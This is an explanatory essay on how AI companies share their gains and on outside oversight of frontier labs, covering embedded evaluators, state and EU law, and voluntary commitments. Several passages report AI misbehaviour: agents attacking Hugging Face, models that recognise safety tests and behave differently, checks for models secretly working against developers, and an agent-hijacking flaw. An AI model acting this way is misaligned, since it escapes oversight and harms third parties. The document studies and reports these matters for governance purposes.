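Claude use varies widely between countries. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of the population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times, so a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. These figures are more than a year old, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, so they may exaggerate the inequality in AI use generally. Richer countries also have more office jobs and better internet connections, which a free service can't change.

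The heaviest users are businesses. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This use benefits the public if those businesses lower their prices or improve their products. Otherwise, their owners may keep most of the gains.

Companies sometimes combine free use with money. In June, Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, plus free credits for Claude. Those grants would total at least $4 million. Credits usually cost a company less than their list price and can create future customers, so an overseer should count them separately from cash.

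### Why OpenAI dropped its profit cap

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above the caps.

OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit its 26% stake instead, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts. Altman had told employees that a cap made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI also needed money, and a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

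To see what the nonprofit gave up, suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion and neither side gained or lost shares later.

| Total profits for the owners (invented figures) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

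The nonprofit gets more from its stake than it would have from the cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it would have gotten far more from the cap if OpenAI dominated the economy. If Altman is right that many companies will share the market, the nonprofit probably lost little. But in that case the cap would rarely have reduced investors' returns, so they had little reason to want it removed.

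### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has more assets than any other American charity. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The figures come from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose report appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

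In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million, or roughly 0.025% of the assets it held at the end of the year. It had owned its new stake for only two months by then, so 2026 is a fairer test of its giving. In March it promised at least $1 billion for the year, about 0.6% of those assets. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one and has no such minimum. It has also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without setting a deadline, and at $1 billion a year that would take 25 years.

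The foundation's earlier record of giving was poor. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it moved its main work into the new business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautions that tax forms don't measure well whether OpenAI serves its mission, because its products may help humanity too.

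Some of the planned spending will deal with AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health. This spending partly compensates people for harm, so not all of it should count as a gain, though it may be an excellent use of the money.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, a month before its shares started trading. The company gave the fund 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share.

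The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this over a charity so that it could give in different ways, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But Anthropic still controls the shares, which it wouldn't if it had given them to an independent charity.

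Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their donations three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. The table uses the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, and figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source of the money | Approximate value | What could delay or stop it |
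|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying charities |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, and can change their minds |

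A donor-advised fund is an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities. Money can stay there for years after the donor receives a tax deduction. The founders' pledges are even less secure, because the company's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

All these figures move with the share price. When it fell from $95 to $87.64, the value of the first two rows fell by about $12 billion. Still, a founder who sincerely wants to give away a fortune has good reasons not to sell everything at once, and a fund only weeks old needs time to choose its projects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* estimates that the three sources together would dedicate about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, an unusually large fraction for any company.

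Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public. At the November price, the fund would be worth about $9 per person worldwide, or a little over $200 per American. A single payment of that size would not replace anyone's lost wages. The fund could make more difference by concentrating on people who have lost their jobs to AI, but someone would have to choose them.

Anthropic has started to distribute much smaller sums. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also committed $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects, according to the company's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). That money goes first to researchers, and workers benefit only if a government or employer acts on the results.

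### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a commitment that AI companies would make before any of them had a serious prospect of enormous profits. A company that signed would have to donate part of its annual profit once that profit became large relative to the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its bracket:

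- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output;
- 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1% of output;
- 20% on profit between 1% and 10%;
- 50% on anything above 10%.

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion a year (both in 2010 dollars).

| Part of the profit | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
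| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| **Total: $5,000 billion** | **9.8% on average** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would keep more than 90% of its profit, and it would always gain by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted this so that a company that signed could still compete with those that hadn't.

The clause is easier to adopt early. In 2019 such profits seemed very unlikely for any given company, so the promise had a low expected cost and directors could easily justify it to shareholders. They can't use that argument once the windfall looks probable, because shareholders would be giving up money they expect to receive. No leading AI company is known to have signed, and the expected cost of signing has risen since 2019.

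### Why Anthropic would owe nothing

Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). With no profit, it would owe nothing under the clause, and this would still be true if its revenue and costs had both been ten times as large.

The world now produces more than $110 trillion a year, so the first donation would be due only when annual profit passed about $110 billion. Anthropic earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Four quarters like that would total $3.9 billion, less than 4% of the threshold.

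O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for extreme profits, so a company could transform the economy for years without owing anything. Anthropic's computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, to about $18.8 billion. That is 57% of its revenue, and it went to suppliers that have made no such pledges. A clause that bound only AI developers would miss the profits of the companies that sell them chips and data centres.

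Donations can also reduce the profit used to calculate how much a company would have to donate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* mentions a $2 billion non-cash charge for the employee donation match. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A clause would therefore need a rule against counting a gift twice, as a cost and as part of what the company owes.

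Shareholders can become rich while a company reports losses. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, less than three weeks after it disclosed the third-quarter loss. The Public Benefit Fund gets some of that value because it owns shares, which makes it more useful than the Windfall Clause as long as the company reinvests heavily. The clause would be more useful if a company earned trillions and its owners had no other duty to share them.

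### What open diffusion shares

Supporters of open diffusion can point to savings that don't depend on anyone's generosity. Krikorian cites Mozilla's finding that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. By those figures, closed models do two thirds of the work for 96% of the money, so they cost about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. If users of open models had paid closed prices for the same work, the world's total spending on AI would have been about 44% higher.

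The real saving is probably smaller. At 12 times the price, people would have used AI less, and they may reserve closed models for the hardest tasks. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines also pays for chips and electricity, which may not appear in the revenue figure. Krikorian doesn't say how Mozilla measured "work". If it counted the text that models process, a long, easy job would count for more than a short, difficult one. Mozilla also has an interest in showing that people use open models widely.

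Another estimate makes open models look much less important. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, drew on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers to estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of businesses' spending on language model APIs. This suggests that three companies dominated the part of the market where customers pay. It doesn't contradict Mozilla's estimate, because a model that a business downloads free adds nothing to this spending.

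Download counts are even harder to interpret. Meta announced in March 2025 that downloads of its Llama models had reached a billion, but one person can download the same model many times, and automated systems routinely do. A single copy may serve a million people or sit unused on a disk. Similarly, Mozilla's figure that 79% of developers build with open models doesn't show how much of their work relies on those models.

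Local ownership is a separate benefit. A hospital in Kenya that runs an open model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or leaves the country, and it can pay local engineers to adapt the model. Yet Krikorian warns that control is moving to the software around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. He compares this to farmers who owned their tractors but depended on the manufacturer for the software. A business that runs an open model could similarly come to depend on one company's tools.

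Low prices also do not replace a salary. A translator who loses her job to a cheap open model gains little from being able to run it herself, and her former employer gets most of the saving. Open diffusion therefore needs taxes or public support for displaced workers at least as much as stewardship does, and under it no large developer has billions of dollars in shares to give away.

### Taxes and public wealth funds

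Both Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed sharing the gains from AI through government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks AI could bring very fast growth and very high inequality together. If AI permanently reduces demand for workers, he thinks many people will need long-term income support. He suggests funding a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, through taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person their own investments.

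OpenAI's policy agenda refers to tax modernisation, public wealth funds and "adaptive safety nets". A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens. Alaska's fund, for example, invests some of the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to Fortune (2026), Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of AI companies through such a fund.

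These options differ in what they can collect from a company like Anthropic. A tax on profits has the same weakness as the Windfall Clause, because a company with no taxable profit pays nothing. A capital gains tax collects from shareholders, but usually only when they sell. A public stake gains value with the company from the start. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion, about as much as Anthropic's own fund, but an elected government would decide how to use it.

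Voluntary giving can also reduce tax revenue. Under US law, a founder who donates shares to charity generally avoids capital gains tax on them. If the founder instead sold $1 billion of shares that originally cost almost nothing, the federal tax would be about $238 million. With a donation, the charity gets the full $1 billion, but the donor, rather than voters, chooses the cause.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause mainly because it needs only a company's agreement, whereas a tax needs a political majority. The clause could also distribute money internationally. The United States can tax Anthropic, but a call-centre worker in Manila can't vote for an American politician who promises to spend the revenue on her. A company fund could get money to her sooner if its managers chose to.

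Amodei and OpenAI don't specify tax rates or the size of a public stake, so their support commits them to little for now. Anthropic is willing to spend money on policy. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A comparable effort for a specific tax on companies like itself would be much better evidence than an essay that it supports sharing the gains.

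### Who decides, and who can enforce the promise

In 2025 OpenAI asked a temporary commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, how its nonprofit should give. The commission recommended consulting widely with affected communities, but its advice was not binding. Anthropic's board decides whether to add shares to the Public Benefit Fund, and the company's trust can elect most of the board. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will work. So far neither company has given the people it wants to help a binding vote on spending.

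| Way of sharing | Who can enforce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of a closed model | Nobody outside the company | The company limits or ends free access |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | The foundation spends very slowly |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Mainly Anthropic's board | The board delays payments or favours causes that help the company |
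| Founders' pledges | Nobody | A founder gives less, or nothing |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract allows to sue | The company reports low profits |
| Tax | Tax authorities and courts | Companies avoid it, or politicians repeal it |
| Public stake | The government, as a shareholder | The shares lose value, or a later government sells them |
| Published weights | Nobody needs to, for models already released | The developer stops publishing new ones |

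The attorneys general can act if the OpenAI Foundation misuses charitable money, but slow spending is harder to challenge when no law sets a minimum. A steward could solve this by committing to a minimum itself. If the foundation promised to pay out 2% of its assets each year, or about $3.3 billion on its present holdings, anyone could check its tax filings to see whether it kept the promise.

Those filings arrive late, however. The foundation's figures for 2025 became public only in December 2026. An overseer should ask for quarterly accounts that separate pledges from cash paid to outside recipients, and should value free credits at what they cost the company to provide. If a fund's value rises for several years while its payments stay flat, the company is mostly accumulating shares in the public's name.

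## Giving outsiders the power to check the company

Quarterly accounts and safety tests would be of little use unless someone outside the company could ask about them and act on a bad answer. Applied here, Bovens's three conditions of accountability (information, debate and consequences) mean asking what outsiders can see, what they may say, and what they can stop.

The number of outsiders watching frontier companies grew quickly in autumn 2026. The table leaves out the companies' own boards and trusts.

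| Body | What it sees | What it may say | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, minus narrow redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, data and staff agreed for each assessment | Their findings, with redactions | Nothing |
| Government test institutes in the UK and US | Models that companies choose to share | Their test results | Nothing |
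| California, under SB 53 | Published safety policies, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | It can accuse a company in court | No release, but it can seek fines |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No release, but it can seek fines |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself on request | Its decisions | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and impose fines |
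| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever the company and auditor agree | Whatever the company and auditor agree | Nothing |

Only the European Commission has a standing power to take a model off the market. The US government forced a model's withdrawal in June 2026, but it used a one-off export order.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. The six evaluators have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same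 risks, except about restricted subjects, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

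Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which means they can't own its shares or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access and computing credits. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious, because even an evaluator that takes no payment could lose the access its research depends on if it embarrassed Anthropic.

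METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

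Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study that began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

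The race model partly supports him, since publishing a recipe for faster research would bring competitors closer together. But rivals will nearly always want the evidence that explains how fast a company is moving. Anthropic could reduce the problem by showing the full version to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could confirm or dispute METR's conclusions without revealing the details.

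### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.
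- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Publishing information from interviews is more restricted. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

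Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers will not learn what the engineer said.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This requirement could easily deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak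 to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say over too much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article also says that when three outsiders investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Zvi considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable, but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

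### What state and European law can compel

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a regulator does not need the company's invitation. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days (or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger) and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit or let the state stop a release.

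The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was about $17 billion. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Fines this small will work mainly through the publicity and court cases that come with them.

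ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI now has to answer to a court it did not choose, and it cannot end the proceedings by withdrawing access.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Final Authority in AI Governance*). Developers must document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model, ordering its withdrawal or imposing a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

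These powers mostly cover models that a company offers in the EU. A laboratory that used a powerful new model only inside its California offices might therefore have to give California a summary of the risks but fall outside the Commission's powers. This is a serious gap because a company's leaders could misuse a model most easily in-house.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies accepted internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

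CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those controls and aimed to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

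An auditor that starts in December may therefore have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The companies will also choose their own auditors. OpenAI already counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the Accord, so the deadline might change little at OpenAI.

The Accord could still be useful at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which have been less prominent than Anthropic and OpenAI in announcing embedded evaluators. On 1 January, an overseer should ask each company for its auditor's name, the contract's publication rules and the number of staff assigned. The Accord provides no penalty for missing that date.

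### Why one study fails the voluntary commitments

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares voluntary commitments by AI laboratories with five other ways of governing technology. He rates each on six standards from political theory. Four of the standards matter most here:

- Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept.
- Accountability requires Bovens's three conditions.
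- Corrigibility requires outsiders to have enough authority to correct or halt a system.
- Non-domination requires that nobody hold an unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives.

The last standard, freedom from domination, comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A tenant whose landlord could evict her without giving a reason has to keep him happy, even if he is kind and never uses the power. She is free of domination only if she can challenge an eviction before someone who can overrule him. Similarly, a hospital that depends on a company's model is dominated if the company can cut off its access at will, however well the company behaves.

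| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Laboratories' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments also lack resilience, because nothing outside the company takes over if its internal safety work collapses. Rost calls the underlying problem self-referential opacity. The company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, so publishing more information does not make the evaluation independent.

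One of his examples is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. In 2023 the company had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including detailed warning tests, by the time a model needed the third level. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards before publishing those tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system, and that its website described the changes. Both accounts can be true, but no outsider had the authority to decide whether the replacement was good enough.

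Rost warns that the ratings are one person's judgement and that six cases can't show what causes failure. Laboratories' commitments may rate poorly because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. His rating for corrigibility looks generous, since his question is about *outside* authority but he gives the laboratories credit for correcting themselves. The EU's "strained" rating for accountability may be too harsh for frontier models, because it partly reflects slow national authorities, whereas the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

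Part of the accountability rating is also out of date. Rost describes self-reporting without external verification as the only mechanism, but METR has since inspected Anthropic's internal evidence and published a different interpretation of it. This improves information and debate but does little for consequences, because Anthropic can disregard METR's criticism.

Better access also can't solve every problem Rost identifies. He cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with up to 80% accuracy and changed their behaviour, so even an evaluator with every document and full access to the weights could get a misleading result. This makes records of how models behave in ordinary internal use especially valuable, since models are less likely to treat that work as a test.

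### Who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from the decision to go ahead rather than from the model. They want every frontier company to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company have the power to stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
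3. What will the company do if AI starts building new AI too quickly for people to check?

An adequate answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can meet the last requirement by saying so. These rules make it hard to answer with a general statement of values such as "Safety is everyone's responsibility," which contains none of the four.

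Rosenbacke and colleagues object to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, as Anthropic does. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. The supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product or block a dividend if those fail. METR gets no fee from Anthropic, so it has some of the same financial independence, but it can't give Anthropic orders. Credit Suisse shows that legal powers are not enough on their own. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

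They propose that laboratories pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

A contract could give outsiders this power before any law did. But a laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so the four authors think lasting supervision needs legislation. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose this interest. Their proposal would probably increase demand for such tools, though its questions are useful without them.

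### Putting the questions to Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its governance than most of its competitors, which makes it a fair company to test.

| Question | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no? | For the policy, but not routinely for each release | Yes | None announced | Partly: Mythos Preview |
| Who outside checks? | An organisation, METR | 15 October 2026 | Six evaluators, but no count of decisions they changed | METR has no power to stop anything |
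| What if AI builds AI too fast to check? | None announced | None announced | An estimate from METR | None announced |

Internal checks are the strongest answer. Anthropic's policy requires executives to approve major safety decisions, and in October 2024 the company put a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, in charge of the policy as Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, which cost it sales. But outsiders can't tell how often an employee has objected to a release, or how often the objection changed the plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that count more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or poor work beforehand.

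The third question is the most urgent for Anthropic. ETV Bharat reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each generation takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. The second figure can be roughly estimated for Anthropic from METR's review, which covered the models that existed on 15 July and came out 113 days later, on 5 November. By then METR had published an assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

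Those 113 days include the time Anthropic took to write its own report, so they overstate how long METR needed. Still, a warning in November could not have affected decisions the company made in August. Anthropic has an early warning threshold, but it decides for itself whether its models have crossed it. If METR's doubts had triggered an independent ruling within, say, two weeks, the threshold would have worked more like a rule.

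### The case for leaving decisions with the companies

The companies' best defence is that they have the expertise. Wang, who argues for moving many decisions to the organisations that use AI, still accepts that developers often see a model's dangers first. An outsider with a veto might block a safe model out of ignorance, and patients or software defenders would bear part of the cost. (Wang has his own commercial interest, since he promotes a system for controlling AI agents.)

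Expertise is a good reason to put evaluators inside the company and to take its staff's views seriously, but a weaker reason to let the company make the final decision. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works internally. The company could then present its evidence, and the regulator could lift the order if it was good enough. Wang warns of "authority without consequence", because a developer may control an action whose harms fall mainly on someone else.

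Outsiders can also be at least as expert as the company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's institute, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI had invited the institute to test the system, and both sides benefited. If the institute also had a right to test, it would depend less on being invited.

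Another defence is that outside checks are growing without compulsion. METR's first public exercise, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and Claude. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. They also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This is progress, but a company could refuse to take part next time, just when it had something to hide.

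METR has also assessed several Chinese open-weight models without their developers' involvement. Outsiders don't need permission to test a model once its weights are published, but the weights don't reveal what the developer uses in-house or which warnings its staff ignored.

### What Anthropic has asked lawmakers to do

The companies can also point out that they have asked for binding law. In June 2026, alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic published a legislative proposal for models above a set amount of computing power. It would require qualified third parties to test these models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei compared this to US aircraft regulation. He had also supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

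Critics suspect regulatory capture, which can take the form of rules so expensive that small competitors can't comply. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs could favour established companies and concentrate power. If testing cost $10 million, a company with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend about 0.015% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

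Thresholds are supposed to prevent this. The laws in California and New York put their main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the same test would cost at most 2% of revenue. Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. For example, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Still, the June proposal would have imposed its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its closest competitors, so this form of capture doesn't fully explain it.

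Capture can also mean writing a rule that hardly restrains its author. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions, which look weaker than those in the June proposal.

| Issue | June 2026 | Leaked October bill |
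|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators would need no licence |
| When the government can block a model | When outside tests lead it to find the risk unacceptable | When it can show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| State laws | Anthropic had supported three of them | The bill would override some |

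Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

There is a respectable argument for involving a court. In June, Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the export order that month showed how suddenly a government could act. The leaked bill's requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe is harder to defend, because an early warning is useful only if someone can act before the danger is imminent. METR thought it *plausible* that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which is far short of that standard. Under the bill, the government would probably have to wait until the best time to intervene had passed.

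A leaked draft may be a bargaining position, so it does not prove that Anthropic's public support for regulation was insincere. But lawmakers should give more weight to the legislative text a company circulates than to its chief executive's essays. To check whether a company is proposing a law it already satisfies, they can ask what the draft would have forced it to do differently in the past year.

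### Whom the public trusts

Surveys give little support to a company that cites public trust to back its claim to act for the public, though they don't show much more trust in the government.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Many people therefore wanted more regulation from a government they did not expect to regulate well.

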